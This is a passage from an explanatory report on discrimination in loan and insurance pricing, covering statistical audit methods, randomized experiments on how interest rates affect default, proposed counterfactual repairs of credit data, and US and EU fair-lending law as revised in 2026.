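Debt-to-income ratio accounts for the largest share of the indirect part, at 2.4 points, followed by credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio. The direct estimate is fragile, because an unrecorded factor could reduce it to zero if it made applicants 1.68 times as likely to be Black and 1.68 times as likely to be refused.

The proof behind these estimates is also incomplete. It assumes that anyone given certain finances would be refused as often as the applicants who already have them, but Rajamanickam allows unrecorded factors to affect both finances and refusals. One such factor, inherited wealth, would make the assumption false, just as it did for the natural effects. The 1.9 points are better read as a difference in refusals between people with similar recorded finances, which is close to a test of conditional parity. Rajamanickam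 describes them as a lower bound on direct discrimination, but that bound is not secure.

Another problem is that the public data do not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from approved applicants' interest rates and from the lender's stated reasons for refusing the others. If a lender charged Black borrowers more than equally creditworthy White borrowers, this method would give the Black borrowers lower scores, which would then appear to explain part of the gap. The control depends partly on the lender's decisions, as in the example of preferred status. The study also measures refusals, so it does not show how much of a gap in loan terms is direct.

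### Testing prices that an algorithm sets

Once auditors have agreed on the covariates, they still have to decide whether the remaining gap could be due to chance. They usually fit a regression, a formula that predicts the price from group membership and the permitted covariates, and calculate a standard error for the coefficient on group membership. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that the usual standard error is wrong for most pricing algorithms.

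The usual method treats the difference between the actual and predicted price as random noise, with the same spread for everyone. But a pricing algorithm normally gives the same customer profile the same price every time. The differences arise because the auditor's formula is simpler than the algorithm, and they may be larger for some groups or neighbourhoods than for others. If X is the table of audit variables and rᵢ is the prediction error for profile i, the two estimates of the coefficients' variance are

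- usual: σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the average squared error
- corrected: (XᵀX)⁻¹(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²)(XᵀX)⁻¹.

The corrected version uses each profile's own error instead of one average error for all profiles. The correction can make the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, larger or smaller.

Huang and Hooker applied a refined form of the correction to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The news organisation ProPublica had collected each insurer's price for the same hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record, in up to 923 ZIP codes. Quotes averaged $482 a year in ZIP codes where most residents were not White and $356 elsewhere. After adjustment for the average cost of claims in the area and whether it was in Chicago, every insurer charged more in the minority ZIP codes, by $34 to $158 a year.

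The corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. The correction did not change the main finding, because the price gaps were large enough to detect with either method. It mattered much more in a test for proxy discrimination, which checks whether a permitted covariate is standing in for race. The auditor fits the regression with and without the minority indicator and measures how much the covariate's coefficient changes.

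The usual calculation treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the coefficients tend to rise and fall together, which makes their difference much less uncertain than calculated. Correcting for this reduced the standard error by 92% on average. The change in the coefficient on local claims costs was statistically significant for all 34 insurers with the corrected method, compared with none under the usual one. For 16 of them, the change was also larger than 10%, the threshold Huang and Hooker had chosen for flagging an insurer.

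These results are about car insurance, and Huang and Hooker leave tests on credit scoring and mortgage pricing to future work. The correction should matter most for lenders that set prices automatically, like the platform that Coots and colleagues audited. It may matter less where borrowers negotiate, as many US mortgage borrowers seem to do.

An auditor can also compute the standard error correctly and still have chosen the wrong covariates. The insurance industry objected to ProPublica's analysis because average claims in an area are an imperfect measure of each company's own risks. This objection concerns an omitted variable, so correcting the standard error does not answer it.

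Huang and Hooker would also pass a company only if the data show that its gap is within a tolerance fixed in advance. In an ordinary significance test, a small or noisy sample helps the company, because the auditor may fail to detect a real gap. Suppose the gap at equal income in a loan book is probably between −$500 and $1,300, and the tolerance is $1,000 either way. An ordinary test would find no significant gap, but under Huang and Hooker's rule the auditor would need more data.

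### Data that could settle the dispute

To explain the $1,000 gap at equal income, researchers would need every covariate the lender used and a record of which ones the lender created itself, such as customer status or an internal score. They would also need the amount each person requested, each offer the lender made and the final terms. These records would show whether group B asked for less, received smaller offers or turned down larger ones.

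They would need repayment records for high and low earners in both groups to assess the $2,000 that follows from income mix. Ideally, the lender would have varied loan sizes at random within a safe range, so researchers could separate the effect of income from the effect of loan size. Wage and employment histories could help show how much of the income difference came from earlier discrimination.

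Both parts also require recorded group membership, since inferred race can bias the estimates.

Existing studies have only some of this information. Coots and colleagues' audit lacked recorded race and gender, while US mortgage reports omit cash reserves and the offers borrowers declined before choosing a loan. Even with complete data, people could disagree about whether a lender should compensate for low wages it did not cause.

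## Where the views part: whether loan terms change repayment

Every side in the dispute over loan terms relies on repayment records. Lenders use them to set prices, and auditors use them to compare returns or decide who was qualified. But harsh terms may cause some of the recorded defaults, which then appear to justify those terms. The problem is more serious the more strongly terms affect repayment, and a few lenders have measured that effect by setting terms at random.

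### One borrower at two interest rates

Suppose a woman borrows $12,000 for three years and can spare $400 a month. At an interest rate of 10%, her monthly instalment is $387 and she repays the loan. At 16%, it is $422 and she defaults. If Y(z) is 1 when she repays under terms z and 0 when she defaults, then Y(10%) = 1 and Y(16%) = 0.

Her lender observes only whether she repays at the rate it charges. If it charges 16%, an auditor testing equalized odds will count her as a defaulter, and her approval will raise the false positive rate. If it charges 10%, she will repay, and the same approval will raise the true positive rate. Equalized odds treats Y, whether an applicant would repay, as a fixed fact about the applicant, but for this woman it depends on the loan terms.

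Defaults like hers can also hide an overcharge from an auditor who compares returns, as in the earlier example of safe borrowers charged 10.2%. How much of the overcharge they hide depends on how many borrowers default this way. Suppose groups A and B contain identical borrowers, and the lender charges A 10% and B 16%. With the same pricing formula and costs as before, the lender earns its required 6% on both groups if 5.7% of group A and 13.2% of group B default. If the higher rate raised group B's defaults only to 6%, the lender would earn 11.4% on group B, and the auditor could easily detect the overcharge.

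### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it made, and only under the terms it set. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The table shows how little a lender learns about repayment from four applicants.

| What happened | Would repay at 10%? | Would repay at 16%? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed at 10% and repaid | Yes | Unknown |
| Borrowed at 16% and defaulted | Unknown | No |
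| Turned down an offer at 16% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Applied, but the lender refused | Unknown | Unknown |

Comparing the first two applicants does not show what the extra six points did, because the lender may have charged the second more for being riskier to begin with. Setting rates at random would remove that difference, but another would remain if applicants knew the rate before they accepted. People who accept a 16% offer may have no better option, and they might default more often at any interest rate. An experiment therefore has to separate selection (who takes the loan) from the burden of repaying it.

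### Surprise discounts in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, did this with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year on small four-month loans. The lender wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records and randomized three interest rates:

- The offer rate appeared in the letter.
- The contract rate was what the client actually paid. The lender revealed it only after approving the application, and in 41% of cases it was lower than the offer rate.
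- The future rate applied to later loans. The lender promised 47% of clients that they would keep their contract rate for a year if they repaid on time, and told them so only after completing the paperwork.

Clients decided whether to apply based only on the offer rate. If people who responded to different offers then paid the same contract rate, any difference in their default rates reflects selection. Among people who accepted the same offer, differences in default between those who paid different contract rates reflect the price itself. The promise about future loans isolates incentives, because it gives people a reason to repay without changing what they owe now.

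Among the 4,348 people who borrowed, the effect of the contract rate was small and uncertain. In the clearest estimate, cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the share of months in which borrowers were behind by about 3%, and that result was only marginally significant. The evidence for selection was also weak. The promise of cheaper future loans had a much larger effect, reducing default by 13% to 21%. Karlan and Zinman's best-known estimate, that moral hazard (borrowers making less effort when they have less to gain) causes this share of default, comes from that promise and does not measure the effect of the current interest rate.

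In an earlier draft, Karlan and Zinman suggest why the contract rate might matter so little for repayment. A higher rate leaves the borrower with less cash, but someone with several debts may pay the most expensive one first. A borrower could therefore give a loan lower priority after the lender cuts its rate. If so, an auditor cannot safely fill the gaps in the table by assuming that anyone who repays at 16% would also repay at 10%.

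The draft also reports that higher offer rates attracted riskier women but not riskier men, although Karlan and Zinman warn that something other than gender might explain this. Where that pattern holds, a lender that quotes women higher rates will attract riskier female borrowers, so its records will appear to support charging women more even if the higher rates themselves cause no defaults.

### Randomized terms on Mexican credit cards

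In *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) avoided selection by studying people who already had a card. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to one of eight combinations of terms, each with an annual interest rate of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% and a minimum monthly payment of 5% or 10% of the debt. The terms lasted 26 months, starting in 2007, and the new rates applied to existing debt as well as new purchases.

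Among customers with the 45% rate and the 5% minimum, 19% defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points. Over the first 18 months the reduction was about one point, but officials at Mexico's central bank had predicted 8.6. For the newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months, the cut made no detectable difference, even though 36% of them defaulted at the higher rate. Karlan and Zinman's draft reported the opposite pattern, in which the contract rate mattered more for clients who had borrowed from the lender less often.

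Doubling the minimum payment raised the default rate by 0.8 percentage points by the end of the experiment. The bank then returned everyone to its usual terms. By the end of 2014, the default rate among customers who had faced the higher minimum was about one percentage point lower than among the others, perhaps because they had paid off more of their debt. The long-run result is only borderline significant, but it shows that the same change in terms can look harmful after two years and helpful after seven.

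The researchers also linked borrowers to employment records and used layoffs at shrinking firms to estimate the effect of losing a job. A job loss raised the chance of default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in the interest rate over the same period. The difference seems to come from the amount of cash involved. Losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months raised default by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether through interest, a higher minimum payment or lost wages. A group with less secure jobs would therefore default more often even if lenders gave everyone identical terms.

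### How far an overcharge can justify itself

These results indicate how strong the circular effect is likely to be. Economists summarize such responses as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in defaults for each 1% change in the interest rate. When the Mexican bank cut its rate by two-thirds, defaults fell by 13%, an elasticity of 0.20.

Castellanos and colleagues compare this with earlier work. They calculate an elasticity of 0.27 for the South African experiment and only 0.01 for *Measuring the welfare cost of asymmetric information in consumer credit markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2022), which used an experiment at a large online lender to estimate the losses that arise when borrowers know more about their own risk than lenders do. Two other studies imply much stronger responses, of 1.8 and 2.2.

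The next table applies each elasticity to group B, whose interest rate is 16% instead of 10%. The last column gives the interest rate at which the lender would earn its required 6% return, given the new default rate.

| Elasticity | Group B's default rate | Rate the defaults would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (DeFusco and colleagues) | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 (Castellanos and colleagues) | 6.4% | 10.5% |
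| 0.27 (Karlan and Zinman) | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| 1.8 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| 2.2 | 13.3% | 16.1% |

At the three lower elasticities, the extra defaults would justify less than one of the six extra points, and an auditor comparing returns would still find most of the overcharge. At the highest elasticity, they would justify all six points, and the auditor would not detect the overcharge. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because the borrowers had been customers for different lengths of time.

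The table is only a rough guide because it applies results from credit cards and very expensive short-term loans to an ordinary loan at 10%. But the two experiments that best separate burden from selection both suggest that interest rates have a weak effect on repayment. Treating Y as fixed is therefore a tolerable approximation for most borrowers when the lender changes only the rate. The approximation fails for people close to the limit of what they can afford, like the woman with $400 a month to spare.

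Neither experiment randomized loan amount or length, the terms with the largest gaps in the datasets that Majumdar and colleagues studied. The evidence is therefore weakest on the terms most important to their argument.

### Rewriting the records

Majumdar and colleagues propose to correct for past terms in two ways, both using the causal network described earlier.

The first is a treatment-fair dataset. The analyst identifies the group that past terms harmed and replaces each member's terms and outcome with estimates:

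z\* = Z(s′, X(s′)) and y\* = Y(s, x, z\*).

These are the same counterfactual terms and outcome that TTD and TTD-E use. A man's record changes from (s, x, z, y) to (s, x, z\*, y\*), while the other group's records don't change. For example, the record of a man who borrowed 3,000 marks and defaulted might change to show that he borrowed 2,750 marks and repaid. The researchers require that the repaired group repays at least as often as before. A lender can then train its approval model on the new records.

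The second is a treatment-fair risk score. An ordinary score estimates P(Y = 0 | X = x, Z = z), the chance of default given the applicant's covariates and terms. Removing the terms from the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because they have already influenced the outcomes it learns from. The fair score instead averages over one distribution of terms, π, for everyone:

R_fair(x, s) = E[P(Y(s, x, z′) = 0)], with z′ drawn from π.

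Suppose borrowers with a particular financial record have a 5% chance of default at 10% interest and a 15% chance at 16%. If group A paid 10% and group B paid 16%, a model that can infer the group will score them at 5% and 15%. If the score instead averages the default risk over the rates assigned by π, and π assigns the lower rate three-quarters of the time, both groups get 7.5%.

That score is a fairer way to compare the borrowers, but it does not predict the result of any particular loan. A lender about to charge someone 16% interest still faces a 15% chance of default. The score therefore helps only if the lender also changes its terms.

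For German Credit and Home Credit, the researchers set π to the terms that women received. Men's estimated risk fell, especially in German Credit. Men in that dataset already had lower scores than women, so the correction widened the gap.

### Who gains from the repaired terms

Majumdar and colleagues measured how the repaired dataset affected lenders and borrowers. The lender's expected loss is the average of (1 − y) × amount, where y is the estimated chance of repayment, so the calculation assumes that a default costs the lender the whole loan.

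| | Lender's expected loss | Borrower's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, men before (rupees) | 576,590 | 422,114 |
| Home Credit, men after | 568,157 | 391,111 |
| Home Credit, women | 586,693 | 290,209 |
| German Credit, men before (marks) | 1,164 | 496 |
| German Credit, men after | 940 | 394 |
| German Credit, women | 1,221 | 312 |

Losses on men fell by 1.5% in Home Credit and 19% in German Credit, while men's interest fell by 7% and 21%. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that both sides benefit, but the interest that men save is income the lender loses. In German Credit the lender still gains overall, because it saves 224 marks in losses and forgoes 102 in interest. In Home Credit it loses overall, because it saves 8,433 rupees and forgoes 31,004.

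The interest figures also depend on strong assumptions. The datasets lack interest rates, so Majumdar and colleagues assumed a 10% rate for every German loan and a 15-year term for every Home Credit loan, as they explain in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper. With a uniform rate, borrowers who receive smaller, shorter loans automatically pay less interest. They also have less money to use, but the calculation leaves out that disadvantage.

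For German Credit, the formula multiplies each borrower's interest by the chance of repayment, so it counts someone certain to default as paying no interest. Preventing a default therefore makes the borrower appear worse off. This may explain a result in the researchers' simulated data, where women had received larger and longer loans than men. Giving them men's terms reduced the lender's loss from 4.14 to 3.14 but raised women's interest from 0.36 to 0.55, on the simulation's own scale. Majumdar and colleagues took this to mean that the repair helped the lender at women's expense. If they used the German Credit formula, the increase may only mean that more women repaid.

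### Simulated outcomes and the choice of remedy

No borrower received the repaired terms. The same network proposes those terms and predicts whether the borrower will repay, so an error in its estimate of how terms affect repayment will make the repair look better or worse than it is.

The experiments offer a rough check on the network's prediction. In German Credit, treating men as women would cut the median loan by 238 marks and shorten it by less than a month. The network predicts that this would prevent a net seven defaults, about 10% of the men's total. At the Mexican bank, cutting the interest rate by two-thirds reduced defaults by 13%. The predicted benefit seems large for such a small change in terms, but the loans are too different and the German sample too small for a firm conclusion.

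The decision to change men's terms also fits poorly with the method's own rules. Majumdar and colleagues describe the group that needs repair as people who received worse terms without a better outcome, which matches the women in their data. They also require that repayment not fall, but giving women men's terms in German Credit would have met that requirement too. In Home Credit, the same change would probably have raised women's defaults slightly.

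Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their repairs are not guaranteed to be optimal and that lenders and borrowers may want different things from a loan. They leave open how to choose terms that balance those interests.

### Testing changed terms on real borrowers

The small trials that Majumdar and colleagues suggest probably could not check their estimates. A lender would need about 13,500 borrowers on each set of terms to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in default from 10% to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. The Mexican bank had 18,000 on each. Testing whether an effect of that size in one group was absent in the other would take about four times as many borrowers in total.

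The lender would also have to prevent selection. It could copy the South African design and reveal the new terms only after a borrower had accepted the original offer. This works well for a lower interest rate, which nobody is likely to refuse, but badly for the smaller loans that Majumdar and colleagues chose as their repair. A man who has agreed to borrow $12,000 may refuse if the lender then offers $11,000. If the lender announced the smaller loan in advance, different people might apply.

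The opposite remedy is easier to test. After women accept their loans, the lender could offer a randomly chosen half of them the larger amount they would have received as men. Some would decline, so the lender should compare all the women who got the offer, including those who declined it, with all those who did not get it. It should follow both groups for several years, because the effect of higher minimum payments in Mexico reversed over time, and record their income or business profits as well as repayment.

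If defaults did not rise, the lender could no longer cite risk as a reason to give those women smaller loans. If defaults did rise, the trial would show how many the larger loans caused and whether the borrowers' gains outweighed them.

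## What the law requires of loan terms

US law covers the terms of a loan as well as the decision to approve it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to credit cards, mortgages and business loans, and forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction". Its protected traits include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other home loans, and forbids discrimination in their "terms or conditions". A lender that satisfies equalized odds in its approvals can therefore still break either law through its prices or loan amounts.

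### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in pricing

Suppose a lender charges men 10% interest and women with the same financial records 12%. This is disparate treatment, because the lender based the rate on sex. Accurate statistics showing that women default more often would not excuse it.

Another lender takes half a percentage point off the rate for anyone with an account at one of its branches. Three-quarters of group A's borrowers have an account but only a quarter of group B's do, so group B pays a quarter of a point more on average. The lender never considers group membership, but the discount may be unlawful where the law recognizes disparate-impact claims. A borrower must first show that a particular policy causes the gap. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it meets a legitimate business need. The borrower can still win by showing that a different policy would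 meet the same need with a smaller gap.

### Creditworthiness and market forces

Bartlett and colleagues, who studied mortgage pricing by fintech lenders, reviewed how courts have applied the business-need defence. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), a federal trial court required a challenged lending practice to have a "manifest relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. Charging borrowers more because they are more likely to default meets that standard.

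In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), Black borrowers challenged a policy that let loan officers and brokers add charges to a rate that already reflected risk. Countrywide attributed the resulting racial gap to competitive market forces. The court rejected this argument and let the case continue, because accepting it would have allowed lenders to price loans on subjective criteria beyond creditworthiness. By the same reasoning, a lender could not justify a gap on the grounds that one group negotiates less. Zhang and Willen suspected that selective discounts for customers who negotiate caused much of the disparity they found in mortgages.

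Both rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Borrowers also have to identify the policy responsible for a disparity, and a claim about prices can fail at the start if they do not. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a case in which a woman used federal mortgage data to show that Black applicants paid higher fees and had lower approval rates than White applicants. The court found her complaint inadequate because statistics are not enough without a specific policy that caused the disparity.

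### The 2026 changes to federal rules

Starting in 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that statement on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act provides no such test. A neutral pricing rule now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait.

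The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders reserve loans for people with a particular need. Previously, a for-profit lender could create one for people who would otherwise be refused or would receive "less favorable terms". The new rule allows these programs only for people who would otherwise be refused, so a for-profit lender can no longer use one to offer better terms to people who already qualify for a loan. The lender also cannot use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

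Another rule, issued on May 1, removes prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Outside researchers have used mortgage data to compare prices, but they will not be able to do the same with the small-business reports.

The Justice Department reached the same conclusion about ECOA on June 12, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The office advises the executive branch, and its opinion does not bind courts. The office argues that discriminating "on the basis of" or "because" of a trait means treating people differently on purpose. Unlike ECOA, the employment and housing laws that the Supreme Court has read more broadly also contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The office accepts that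 a statistical gap can be evidence of intentional discrimination, but not that the gap is enough by itself.

The Fair Housing Act's clause on loan terms poses a problem for this argument. It forbids discrimination "because of" a protected trait and also lacks any phrase about results. Yet in 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the Court relied on a closely related clause about selling and renting homes, which does mention results. ECOA has no such clause.

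The rule's opponents say that "on the basis of" echoes the language the Supreme Court used in *Griggs*, the employment case that established disparate impact. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that says agencies and courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. The Justice Department gives the report little weight because Congress had written the ban on discrimination two years earlier. In 2018, however, the same office informally advised that reading disparate impact into ECOA was reasonable. It now says it was answering a different question, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have had to find the best reading themselves.

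Even the earlier case law is in dispute. In a 2026 study of lenders' fairness testing, Black, Bogen and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that ECOA prohibits disparate impact. The Justice Department counters that no federal appeals court has directly decided the question. Many trial courts have accepted disparate impact claims, while several appeals courts have only assumed that such claims are possible. The Ninth Circuit went further in 1982 and said that a borrower need not prove intent, but that case concerned a breach of a specific regulation.

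### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two fair lending consultancies sued the CFPB on May 27 in Washington, DC. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the agency did not properly weigh the evidence. It also warns that without disparate-impact liability, automated models can reproduce past discrimination in the prices borrowers pay.

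The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The revised regulation therefore applies for now. The court's schedule runs until January 12, 2027, when the CFPB's last written argument is due. The blog expects the losing side to appeal.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It challenges the same three parts of the rule: disparate impact, special purpose credit programs and the ban on discouraging applicants.

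Since the rule took effect, the Fifth Circuit has also considered a disparate-impact claim against a lender, Hope Federal Credit Union, and on August 4 it upheld a judgment for the lender. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the Chamber had asked the court to hold that ECOA does not allow such claims. The Chamber's summary of the decision reports only that the lender won, so it does not show whether the court agreed.

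### Where disparate impact still applies

None of these changes removes disparate impact from the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court based that standard on the statute itself. The same pricing policy can therefore have different legal consequences for a mortgage and a personal loan.

| Pricing practice | Personal loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Charging women more than men with the same record | Unlawful | Unlawful |
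| A branch-account discount meant to exclude group B | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The same discount without that intention, unrelated to risk | Allowed by the revised Regulation B | Open to challenge under the Fair Housing Act |
| Higher rates for a higher predicted risk of default | Allowed | Usually defensible |

Federal agencies may seldom bring the mortgage cases that the law still allows, because a 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That leaves much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. Some state laws also recognize disparate impact, as a consumer group pointed out in its comments to the CFPB on the rule.

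Massachusetts pursued a disparate impact case against Earnest, a student loan company, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of former students at each applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to receive worse terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires testing and written oversight procedures.

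A college's default rate is a disputed covariate. It may help predict whether a student will repay, but using it also penalizes a reliable borrower for the defaults of others who attended the same college. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the rate's predictive value justified the disparity.

### Which remedies a lender can use

Several remedies that researchers propose would count as disparate treatment. Majumdar and colleagues would give men the loan terms they would have received as women, which changes a man's loan because of his sex. The same objection applies to approval adjustments that differ by group and to the model Coots and colleagues simulated, which uses race and gender. Regulation B allows a statistically sound credit score to use age, as long as it does not count against older applicants, but does not allow the score to use any other protected trait.

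A lender has more freedom to change a rule for everyone. It could end the branch discount, stop loan officers from adding charges, or look for covariates that predict repayment more accurately. None of these changes requires the lender to know a borrower's group when it sets the price, although it may need group data to find out which change would help.

The revised regulation creates a new uncertainty because it also covers proxies meant to *advantage* a group. A lender is probably safe if it drops a variable because it has no bearing on risk, but it could face a disparate treatment claim if it adds one mainly to lower group B's rates. The wording is unclear about where an ordinary search for a less discriminatory model falls between these cases.

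Lipton and colleagues argued that a rule that formally ignores group membership should be as legally suspect as one that openly uses it if the two make identical decisions. The CFPB and the Justice Department agree only if the lender deliberately chose a proxy for group membership. If a model learns a proxy during training that nobody intended, the result is not discrimination under the revised regulation.

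### How lenders test their models

Before the 2026 rule, Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination (*The Fair Lending Model*, 2026). Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. The sample did not include small lenders or state regulators.

Lenders usually begin by checking a model's inputs for disparate treatment. Some sort variables into a red list of those that are banned, a yellow list of those that need further study, and a green list of those clearly related to credit. Lenders then test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for disparate impact. Two common measures are the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's, and the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups'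 averages by the standard deviation.

The standardized mean difference can show disparities in loan terms that the adverse impact ratio does not. In the loan book that satisfied equalized odds, the lender approved 76% of each group, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. But group A paid 10% interest on average and group B paid 12%. If individual rates had a standard deviation of four percentage points, the standardized mean difference would be 0.5. A lender that calculated both would find the gap, but would still have to establish whether risk explained it.

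Outside the mortgage market, many lenders rely on inferred race, like the platform that Coots and colleagues audited. They test mainly for race and sex and often neglect other protected traits. One interviewee's institution compared its model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past rate and treated a close match as sufficient justification. This check is circular, as discussed earlier, because past defaults may partly reflect harsher terms.

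If a model fails, many lenders look for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of versions and choose the fairest among those that lose no more than 1% or 2% of performance. Others accept no loss of performance. Executives make the final decision and may keep the original model if they consider the alternative too expensive. Some firms justify a disparity by citing the profit they would lose by reducing it, which is a looser standard than the creditworthiness test in the court rulings.

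Fear of disparate treatment also limits these searches. Many lenders do not let model developers see group data or even the results of the fairness tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, so they could not work out the demographic data from repeated results. Black and colleagues disagree with the common industry view that using group data during development is necessarily disparate treatment.

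Interviewees said that regulators' routine examinations motivated this work more than the threat of lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". These accounts suggest testing will decline now that the CFPB has stopped looking for disparate impact. The two consultancies suing the agency say they have already lost work as lenders cut back, although they have an interest in showing harm. Mortgage lenders and firms in states with their own rules still have a legal reason to continue testing.

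### European Union rules on credit conditions

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but generally excludes mortgages. Member states had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. The conditions for getting credit must not discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or age, but lenders may offer different conditions of access if objective criteria justify them. This wording clearly covers eligibility, but whether it covers interest rates is less certain, although the protection extends to people who already hold a loan.

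The directive also requires lenders to tell consumers when they have used automated processing of personal data to personalize an offer, and it requires member states to take measures, such as caps, against excessively high rates. If a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness automatically, that person can ask for an explanation and a human review. These rights may help a borrower find out why her terms are worse, but they do not require a lender to compare average terms between groups.

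The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for bias, and lenders that use them must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only in strictly limited circumstances. The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The actual start date depends on the final amending law.

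The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for loans. A system that produces credit scores is still covered when lenders use the scores to set interest rates. A separate system that only predicts how high a rate a customer will accept might not be covered, even though its use could lead to different rates for equally risky borrowers.
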